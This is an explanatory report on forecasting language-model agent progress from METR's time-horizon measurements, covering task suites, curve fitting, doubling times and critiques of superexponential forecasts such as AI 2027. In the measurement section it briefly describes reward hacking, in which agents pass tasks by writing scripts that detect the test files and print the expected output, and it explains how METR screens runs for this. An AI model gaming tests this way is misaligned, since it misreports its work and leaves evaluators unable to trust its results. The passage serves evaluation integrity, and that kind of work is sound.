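# Forecasting the progress of language-model agents: do recent gains imply sustained exponential growth?

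## Agent workflows and the measurement of progress by task length

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on huge collections of writing and computer code. People first used them mainly for single exchanges of a question and an answer. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again until a task is done. Agents now write and repair software, analyse data and run experiments. The length of task they can finish has grown from tasks that take a person a few seconds in 2019 to tasks that take a person several working days in November 2026.

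That growth has been roughly exponential, meaning the task length has multiplied by about the same factor in each equal period. Some researchers expect the pace to hold, others expect it to quicken or slow, and some doubt that the measurements can support a forecast at all. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what an agent does on a task and how researchers measure its performance.

### One task from instruction to result

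Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describe a task called munge_data, which takes a skilled person about 56 minutes. The agent has to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, and it must infer the conversion rules from a set of example files.

The details of the following run are invented, but the pattern is typical. The model receives the instruction and replies with a command to list the files in the folder. Software around the model executes the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model then opens the first pair of examples, in which the single name field in the old format has become two fields in the new one. It writes a first version of the script and runs it on all twelve examples. Eleven outputs match, but the twelfth has a date in the wrong order. The model opens that file, corrects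 the rule, runs the script again, finds no mismatch and submits the script. A scoring program then tests it and returns a pass or a fail.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs the loop. For most models, Kwa and colleagues used a plain scaffold that let the model run commands in Python and Bash (a text interface for controlling a computer) and kept the record of the run short enough to fit into the model's input. The choice of scaffold can affect scores. When METR, the research nonprofit where most of that team worked, moved its tests to new software, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored measurably lower. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the drop to the models' sensitivity to scaffold and prompting. Strictly speaking, a test result applies to the agent, meaning the model and its scaffold together.

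An agent workflow is a sequence of steps, carried out by one or more agents, in which each step uses the output of the one before. A company might make munge_data the first step of a longer workflow, in which one agent converts customer records, another loads them into a database, and another checks the totals and drafts a report. If the conversion puts the dates in the wrong order, the report will be wrong unless a later step catches the error.

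Because of that dependence, it helps to keep two properties of a model apart. Answer quality is how good a model's output is on a single question or step. Multi-step reliability is the chance that an agent gets through a whole sequence of steps without a failure it does not repair. Suppose someone asks a model how to convert an American date to the international format, and how to test a conversion script, and both replies are faultless. The same model, at work on forty files, may still submit its script after opening only thirty of them, and the script then breaks on a format that appears in the last ten. Its answers were good and the job failed. (Small error rates on single steps also compound over a long job.)

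Failures like this were common in the early agents. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models and sorted them by cause. Of 32 failures by o1, 16 came from abandoning the task early, often by submitting before looking at all the relevant material, and only 7 from wrong arithmetic or reasoning at a crucial step. In 12 of its 31 failures, the older GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, which o1 did in 2 of 32. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, whose failures came on harder tasks, but it suggests that part of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1 was in recovering from mistakes.

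### Why percentage scores make poor forecasts

Language models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by the percentage the model gets right. Benchmarks are a reasonable way to rank models that appear in the same year, but they are a poor basis for forecasts because scores can't exceed 100%. As models approach that limit, their scores level off whether or not their abilities are still growing, and researchers then call the benchmark saturated. If scores in three successive years are 20%, 50% and 80%, a straight line through them gives a meaningless 110% for the fourth. A curve that bends to stay under 100% gives a forecast of when models will answer nearly all the questions correctly, but not of what else they will be able to do by then.

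Replacing a saturated test with a harder one interrupts the measurement of progress, because a score of 30% on the new test can't be compared with 95% on the old. Kwa and colleagues point out that benchmarks were saturating increasingly quickly, so no single one could measure both GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely complete a sentence of code, and o1, which could finish some tasks that took people more than four hours. They also object that benchmark makers often pick questions because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with people.

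Forecasters would like a scale that has no upper limit, can compare models released many years apart, and uses units that mean something outside the test. In March 2025, METR proposed using human working time. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. The 80% time horizon requires a higher success rate, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

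The proposal works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, which is generally true. Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time and got an R² of about 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit. On average, human time predicted success on a task better than one model's results predicted another's.

### How METR measures a time horizon

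METR measures every agent on a fixed collection of tasks, called a task suite. The suite of March 2025, TH1, held 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, from HCAST, take from one minute to about 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. For example, fixing the faulty input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 (TH1.1). The update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty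 and colleagues, 2026) uses a further version with longer tasks, TH2.

METR then measures each task's length, called its human baseline, by paying people to do the task. For HCAST, METR hired professionals in the relevant field, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. Their screens were recorded, partly so that reviewers could catch anyone who used a forbidden AI tool. The TH1 baselines came from more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

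METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), which a single slow worker distorts less than the ordinary average. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), while the ordinary average is 75. In RE-Bench, people had a fixed period in which to do as well as they could, so METR counts each task as eight hours long and uses the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours as the pass mark. For tasks without a usable human time, which include most of the longest ones in TH1.1, METR relies on estimates.

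METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its running results, describes how it tests agents. Staff first try a new model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and remove spurious failures. They then do six independent runs on every task in the main suite, compared with about eight in Kwa and colleagues' work. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. Where the scoring program gives a graded result, METR sets a threshold at the level of human performance and counts anything below it as a failure.

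Agents also sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by writing a script that recognises the test files and prints the expected output. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches, with other language models that read the run records, and by hand. Several people then review each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score.

METR now has, for each agent, a long list of task lengths with a success or failure beside each. It fits a logistic curve to them, a smooth S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

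p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR finds the values of h and β that best match the observed successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that fifteen variants of one crossword puzzle do not dominate the fit.

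An invented agent makes the arithmetic concrete. It attempts five tasks, six times each.

| Human time for the task | Successes in six runs | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 5 | 83% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 33% |
| 10 hours | 1 | 17% |

With natural logarithms, the best fit is h = 2 hours and β = 1. When β is 1, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t), which makes the table easy to check by hand. For the four-hour task, p is 2 / (2 + 4), or one third. The 50% time horizon is two hours. Setting 2 / (2 + t) equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of half an hour. No task in the table is half an hour long, but the horizon is a point on the curve, which is fitted to all thirty runs.

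For other values of β, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), so a steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together. The invented ratio of four to one is realistic. Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Across models, they found the 80% horizon to be roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the result.

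Real results scatter around the curve far more than the table suggests. To estimate the uncertainty, METR recomputes the horizon thousands of times on random resamples of its task families, tasks and runs, and reports the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, TH1.1 gave a horizon of 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Using the logarithm of task length also assumes that every tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and found the step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI systems than the step from 30 minutes to five hours.

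### From horizons to a doubling time

To get from single agents to a trend, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against the date of its release and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

When the logarithm of the best agents' horizon rises in a straight line over time, the horizon is growing exponentially. Its doubling time in months is log 2 divided by the line's slope, b. If a model released in January has a horizon of one hour and a model released fourteen months later has a horizon of four hours, the horizon has doubled twice, once every seven months. With a dozen models, the points don't fall exactly on a line, so the regression finds the line that passes closest to them. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the estimated doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence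 interval of 171 to 249 days.

Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth factors. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months means 1.7 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 3.3. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives METR's latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, which means 3.3 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 10. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 11 at the slower pace and about 100 at the faster one.

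Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, uses such a figure to make a forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. At the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year, the best agents would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra, who has since joined METR, raised the guess to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. By early March Cotra already thought this guess was much too low, because a new model's horizon had been measured at about 12 hours.

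Long-range forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month, which they count as 167 hours, takes about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the date would be one doubling later, or about seven months. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would be another 4.8 years later. The doubling time is also better measured than the starting point, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together without making the trend much steeper.

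### Two common misreadings

METR's chart of horizons against release dates has reached many people who don't know how METR made it. Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson used that remark as the starting point for a list of myths about the chart.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though it is often misread as the time an agent can run unattended. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent's own running time does not enter into the calculation. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one go what a programmer would build up piece by piece, and they look up less. A long run also does not imply a long horizon. An agent that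 solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, since a thousand people could have solved the problems in parallel. METR counts work as a long task only if it cannot be split up in this way, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds 50% of the time, on average, on tasks that take a person two hours, though people also take it to mean that the agent can do any such task. The average covers very uneven results. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a particular two-hour job is therefore often facing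 near-certain success or near-certain failure, and cannot tell which from the horizon alone.

The figure also applies only to tasks like those in the suite, which come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizon lengths, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

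A two-hour horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR's paid professionals are skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues tested how much that matters on five real issues from one of METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. On work of that kind, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that would take the person who normally does it between 7 and 24 minutes.

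## The case that exponential growth will continue

The simplest forecast for agents extends the exponential trend in METR's past measurements. The best agents' time horizon has doubled more than 15 times since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 27 hours for the best public models of November 2026. Over that period, models grew much larger, companies adopted new training methods, and the lead passed back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic. People who expect the growth to continue argue that a trend that persisted through these changes deserves more trust than any particular explanation of why it should break next year.

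Those who expect exponential growth to continue have difficulty predicting how fast it will be. Agents' time horizon has kept doubling, but the doublings have come closer together, so a forecaster must choose which period to extrapolate from.

### The measured doubling times

METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was a doubling time of 212 days. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revision of that work that included OpenAI's o3, put it at 207 days. In the revision, o3 lay well above the long-run line, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.006). The models of 2024 and 2025 seemed to form a steeper line, but only seven of them had been at the frontier. An early fit to models from 2024 alone had given a doubling time of about three months, which the team thought too fragile to extrapolate. They responded by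 writing the very short tasks in TH1, so that they could test GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the record back to 2019. This was cautious, but the three-month estimate turned out to be the better guide to the next two years.

In January 2026, METR repeated the calculation on the larger suite, TH1.1, and split it by period. The table gives doubling times in days.

| Models in the fit | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
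| 2019 to 2025 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The long-run doubling time is about six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven. It is nearly the same on both suites, partly because METR reused the TH1 results for models from before 2023. The estimates for the trend since 2023 are less certain than they look, with 95% intervals of 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 on the new.

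Some of the difference between the columns comes from the tasks. Two early versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter on the new suite than on the old one, while GPT-5's was 55% longer, which makes the trend steeper even though the models are the same. But the speed-up within each column is larger. On both suites, growth since 2024 has been about twice as fast as growth over the whole period.

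In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on TH2's checkable tasks, though METR's tests of judgment gave weaker results. They also reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), which falls between January's figures of 131 and 89 days. So the pace changed around 2024 but, as far as anyone can tell from results on different tasks, hasn't clearly changed since, which is the best recent evidence for a constant rate.

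An outside check supports METR's estimate of the doubling time more than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

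### Exponential growth against its rivals

Kwa and colleagues compared how well exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves fit the horizons of the 12 frontier models in their data. On a linear curve, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises so steeply that the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, and the other two fitted poorly.

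It is no surprise that a linear curve fails on a series that runs from two seconds to nearly two hours. The failure of the hyperbola is more informative, since some people expect AI progress to take roughly that shape. But the team left two important rivals out of the contest. One was the double exponential, in which the doubling time shrinks steadily:

log(horizon) = a + b × exp(c × (release date + d))

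When c is very small, this curve is almost indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential, so it can never fit much worse than one. Because it has two extra parameters and there were only 12 models to fit, Kwa and colleagues expected it to follow noise. They set aside the S-curve because its early part looks just like an exponential and the data show no sign of levelling off, so tiny changes in the measurements would put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

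Those are good reasons not to fit the curves, but they aren't evidence that the curves are wrong. The 2025 comparison justified the exponential as the simplest curve that fits. It could not rule out a gentle upward bend or a later ceiling, and R² can easily be high over almost 12 doublings even if the pace changed in the last two or three.

Exponential growth does not seem specific to METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repairs to open-source software, and again found exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 70 days. That is probably too short, because the benchmark's makers underestimated how long outsiders need for the easy repairs. METR hired people to do four of the repairs labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the time needed for easy tasks makes the early models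 look less capable than they were, which steepens the trend.

By April 2026, enough newer models existed for a more demanding test. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of ability since about 2023. The first was the logarithm of METR's time horizon on TH1.1, and the second was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI built the third from a collection of mathematics tests and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

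A flexible curve can always fit known points closely, but if it does so by following noise, it predicts later points badly. Epoch AI therefore scored each curve on its predictions for later models. For METR's series, it first fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and measured their prediction error over the next six months. It then added one model at a time to the fit and repeated the test until it reached the end of the data.

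Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on those three. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in 2024. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But the data include only about a year of earlier models, so a break would be hard to detect even if there was one.

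This result can be reconciled with steady exponential growth. Each of the two lines represents exponential growth on a logarithmic scale, so the history becomes one steady rate, a jump, and then another steady rate. However, several curves that steepen continuously predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine which was right. If the growth rate could change once, it could also change again, in either direction, without any sign in the earlier data.

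### From 27 hours to a working month

Forecasters often use a working month of 167 hours as their target. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees begin to earn their keep after about that long, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge that a job requires. Starting from 27 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6

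At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes a little over nine months and gives a date around September 2027. At the old pace of seven months, it takes about 18 months and gives a date around June 2028.

Forecasts that use different doubling times differ more for more distant targets. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to study the market for software, also uses a working year of 2,000 hours as a milestone. That is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. The next table applies the published doubling times to both targets.

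| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (TH1.1) | 196 days | 3.6× | 17 months | 40 months |
| Since 2023 (TH1.1) | 131 days | 6.9× | 11 months | 27 months |
| Since 2024 (TH1.1) | 89 days | 17× | 8 months | 18 months |
| November 2026 update (TH2) | 3.6 months | 10× | 9 months | 22 months |

All four rows start from the same 27-hour horizon. The choice of years changes the forecast by nine months for the working month and by almost two years for the working year. By comparison, if the true horizon were shorter than 27 hours by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible, both targets would be 1.2 doublings further off. At the November pace, that would be a delay of only about four months.

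These dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, reaching 80% success on month-long tasks would take another 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the fast rate. The calculation also assumes that the two horizons grow at similar speeds, as they have over the long run. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of 6.8 months for the 80% horizon between 2019 and November 2025.

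Published forecasts usually come with an uncertainty band, which is easy to overinterpret. *The Customer Is the Builder* draws models at random from the record 10,000 times, refits the line each time and reports the middle 90% of the resulting dates. This range reflects how much the forecast depends on which models happened to come out, but not doubts about METR's tasks or the chance that the trend will change. Kwa and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2025, which put the one-month horizon in mid-2029 with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and from how well the tasks represent real work. Even the slowest row of the table now gives a date about a year before their central estimate.

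Fithian found that equal multiples of task length have not been equally hard for AI systems, so the doublings from 27 hours to 167 hours may not resemble those METR has measured.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the 20 months after March 2025, the time horizon of the best agents kept growing, but faster than the six-year trend predicted. It started at about an hour, and doubling every seven months would have brought it to roughly seven hours by November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, almost four times as long. The doubling time of 131 days would have given about 25 hours, but METR did not publish that doubling time until January 2026, when more than half of the 20 months had passed.

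Some forecasters have instead overestimated progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt looked back at a very fast scenario that he had considered plausible for that year. Companies were about to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers adjust it toward the attempts that scored well. He thought the horizon might reach eight hours by August if this went well enough. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes.

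Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He wrote that even this modest speed-up might have been a one-off bump from o3, followed by ordinary progress. He expected doublings of around 170 days for the next two years, which would bring the horizon to two working weeks around the start of 2028. He also cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

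Fifteen months later, whether Greenblatt's forecast was too slow depends on which task suite supplies GPT-5's starting horizon. Starting from two hours and 17 minutes, a doubling every 170 days gives about 15 hours in November 2026, a little over half of what METR measured. Starting from the 214 minutes that TH1.1 later gave GPT-5, the same growth rate gives about 24 hours, which looks like an excellent forecast.

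By contrast, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months but predicted that growth would slow toward its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up such a large share of companies' computing that they could no longer scale it up as quickly. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November doesn't support a slowdown in 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

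Cotra's forecasts are the most useful to examine because there are two of them for the end of 2026. In January, Cotra guessed a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, which undermined this forecast. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In March, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours.

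Taken at face value, Cotra's January forecast was good and the March revision made it less accurate. At the November pace, 27 hours would grow to about 35 by the end of December, which is within the original range and about a third of the revised figure. Yet the growth rate implied by the March forecast was almost exactly right. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes three doublings in just under 11 months, or one every three and a half months, and METR later reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the rate was right but the December figure was wrong, the most likely cause is that the February and December figures are on different scales.

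An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is 1.2 doublings in about nine months, or one every eight months, whereas METR's own estimate is one every 3.6 months. Growth may have slowed sharply after February, but a more ordinary explanation is that the two figures came from different task suites. The 12 hours came from TH1.1 and was near the top of that suite's range, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that values above 16 hours on TH1.1 were unreliable. The 27 hours came from TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer tasks than the original suite had, along with more open-ended ones. If TH2 is harder than TH1.1 for tasks of the same human length, an agent that scores 27 hours on TH2 would have scored higher on TH1.1, and Cotra's second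 forecast was better than it looks. If the 12 hours was an overestimate, Cotra extrapolated from too high a starting point.

Doubling times measured within a single suite avoid most of this trouble. For a forecast of about a year, the recent rate therefore looks like a better choice than the seven-month doubling time. The recent rate has appeared on three versions of METR's tasks, and forecasts based on the seven-month doubling time have already missed by a wide margin. The case for using the recent rate weakens quickly beyond a year or two, because the faster pace is less than three years old.

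### Why trust a trend without a full explanation?

Those who expect exponential growth to continue usually argue that the horizon has grown steadily because the resources behind it have. This is their response to the reasonable objection that a straight line without a known cause only describes the past. They claim to know the cause only in outline, since nobody can list the discoveries that produced each doubling or derive the rate from first principles.

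Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that each new improvement to models takes more work to find than the last. Until recently, AI companies made up for this by hiring more researchers and buying more computing power, both at roughly exponential rates, which kept the pace of progress about the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the horizon takes 50% more research effort than the last. If the effort available per month also grows by 50% between one doubling and the next, every doubling takes the same time. A company that supplied the 100 units of effort needed for one doubling in seven months would need 150 units for the next, and would supply those in seven months too.

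The record of inputs fits this account fairly well. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* found that the computing power used to train frontier models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, with an R² of 0.98. This series is steadier than the time-horizon series and begins nine years earlier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts an estimate that attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, and the rest to extra computing power. If that split is about right, neither input could have produced the trend alone.

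If progress consists of many small advances, the failure of any one hardly affects the total, which is another reason to expect smooth growth. Suppose researchers find 40 improvements in a year and each lengthens the horizon by 3%. Together they multiply it by about 3.3, which matches the old pace of doubling every seven months. If five of the 40 fail, the factor is still 2.8. So a forecaster can expect similar growth next year without knowing which improvements will arrive, as long as about as many do.

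These two arguments explain the trend's steadiness better than its present speed. *METR Time Horizons* cites work by Whitfill and colleagues, who found that computing power and time horizons had historically both grown by a factor of three to four a year. After 2024, horizons began growing by a factor of about ten a year, but according to the essay, companies' spending on computing did not accelerate to match. Something other than total inputs must have changed. The obvious candidate is the shift to reasoning models and heavy reinforcement learning, which is hard to describe as one small advance among 40. Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025 that such training might have given a one-time boost, after which growth would slow again. They thought it more likely to raise the growth rate, and so far they have been right.

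Greenblatt stayed with an exponential for the more modest reason that it still fitted well after a good number of doublings and the alternatives were more complicated. This is a sound reason to make it the starting assumption, but it doesn't show how long the assumption will hold.

If growth in inputs explains the trend, the growth rate should stay constant only while labour and computing power keep growing as they did before, so forecasters can watch those two inputs for signs of a change. In November 2026 Cotra argued that the labour condition had already failed, because Anthropic's researchers were getting so much help from the company's own models that the amount of research work done no longer depended mainly on how many people the company could hire.

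## The case that growth will speed up

Growth is superexponential when its doubling time keeps shrinking. People expect this of agents for two reasons. The first is that, on METR's scale, an agent good enough at repairing its own mistakes would have no upper limit on task length, so its time horizon would have to rise sharply at some point. The second is that agents now help to build the next agents, so each improvement speeds up the next.

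### A horizon with no upper limit

A competent engineer on a two-year project makes hundreds of mistakes but still finishes, because she notices and fixes most of them. If she can do that for one year, she can probably do it for two. An agent that caught and fixed errors as well as she does could likewise keep going on a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite even though its ability was only human. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if agents are ever to match her, their horizon must first start growing faster than exponentially.

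METR's success curve shows how this could happen. With task length t in hours, the formula for the curve can be rewritten as

log-odds of success = a − β × log t, which gives a 50% horizon of h = e^(a/β)

Here a is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task, and β again sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent completes 88% of one-hour tasks, so a is 2. If β is 0.8, its horizon is 12 hours. Lowering β to 0.6 raises the horizon to 28 hours, 0.4 raises it to 148 hours, and 0.2 raises it to 22,000 hours, or 11 working years. Each equal reduction in β multiplies the horizon by more than the last, even though the agent gets no better at one-hour tasks.

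A looser version of the argument is that later doublings need less new skill. To get from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks, an agent has to learn to plan, use tools and test its work. Someone who can run a one-year project needs to learn much less to run a two-year one.

METR's data so far give little support to either version. Over the long run, the 80% and 50% horizons have grown at nearly the same speed, whereas the 80% horizon would fall further behind if agents' success curves were flattening. Fithian also found that the step from 30 minutes to five hours was harder than the step from 3 to 30 minutes, which is the opposite of what the looser version predicts. These results come mostly from tasks of a few hours or less, so doublings may still become easier at lengths of weeks or months.

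The premise may also be wrong. People, like agents, fail more often on longer projects. If our engineer would fail at most ten-year projects, an agent that matched her would have a long but finite horizon. Even if the premise is right, the horizon could grow exponentially until it reached a working year and only then start growing faster.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Suppose the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

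T + T(1 − r) + T(1 − r)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

As n increases, (1 − r)^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T / r, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into a finite time. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, and each one is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, in November 2029.

The table starts from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 and shows how the forecast depends on r. All times are in months.

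| Each doubling shorter by | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 9.5 | 22.4 | never |
| 5% | 9.1 | 19.6 | 72 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 17.3 | 36 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 13.5 | 18 |

For the working month, the choice of r hardly matters. For anything far beyond a working year, it matters more than every other input.

One way to estimate r is to fit the formula to past doublings. The horizon grew from GPT-2's two seconds in early 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 15.6 doublings in just under eight years. If each doubling had been 10% shorter than the one before, they would have taken about twelve and a half years. A reduction of about 5.5% matches the actual time and puts the infinite horizon in 2032. But a growth rate that changed once, around 2024, and was otherwise constant fits the same record about as well and never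 produces an infinite horizon.

### *AI 2027* and titotal's critique

The best-known use of a superexponential curve is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. One of the forecasting models behind the scenario extrapolated METR's time horizons, with a large share of the probability on a curve where each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

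*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, argued that the shape of this model's curve was an assumption based on arguments like the one about the engineer, and that METR's data hardly constrained it. The curve also matched the earlier horizons badly when it was run backwards.

The assumption matters so much because, in the formula above, the horizon becomes infinite after time T / r, whatever the starting horizon. An agent limited to 27-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can do 27-hour tasks, as long as their next doublings took equally long. titotal found that absurdly short starting horizons barely delayed the model's forecast, so METR's measurements of what agents could do had very little effect on it.

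Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, replied that titotal had found some real mistakes and some poor explanations of the model, and they agreed to fix most of them. They kept their main conclusion that there was a serious possibility of AI systems able to replace the best human programmers by 2027. They also defended the conceptual case for superexponential growth and pointed out that the model gave substantial weight to ordinary exponential growth.

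As titotal rightly argued, the data could not show which growth curve to choose. A forecaster still has to assume one, and an exponential is an assumption too. The forecasters titotal criticized have since said something similar. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it a huge weakness of the time-horizon method that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, which leads to vastly different predictions. They also doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

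Progress so far has been slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months.

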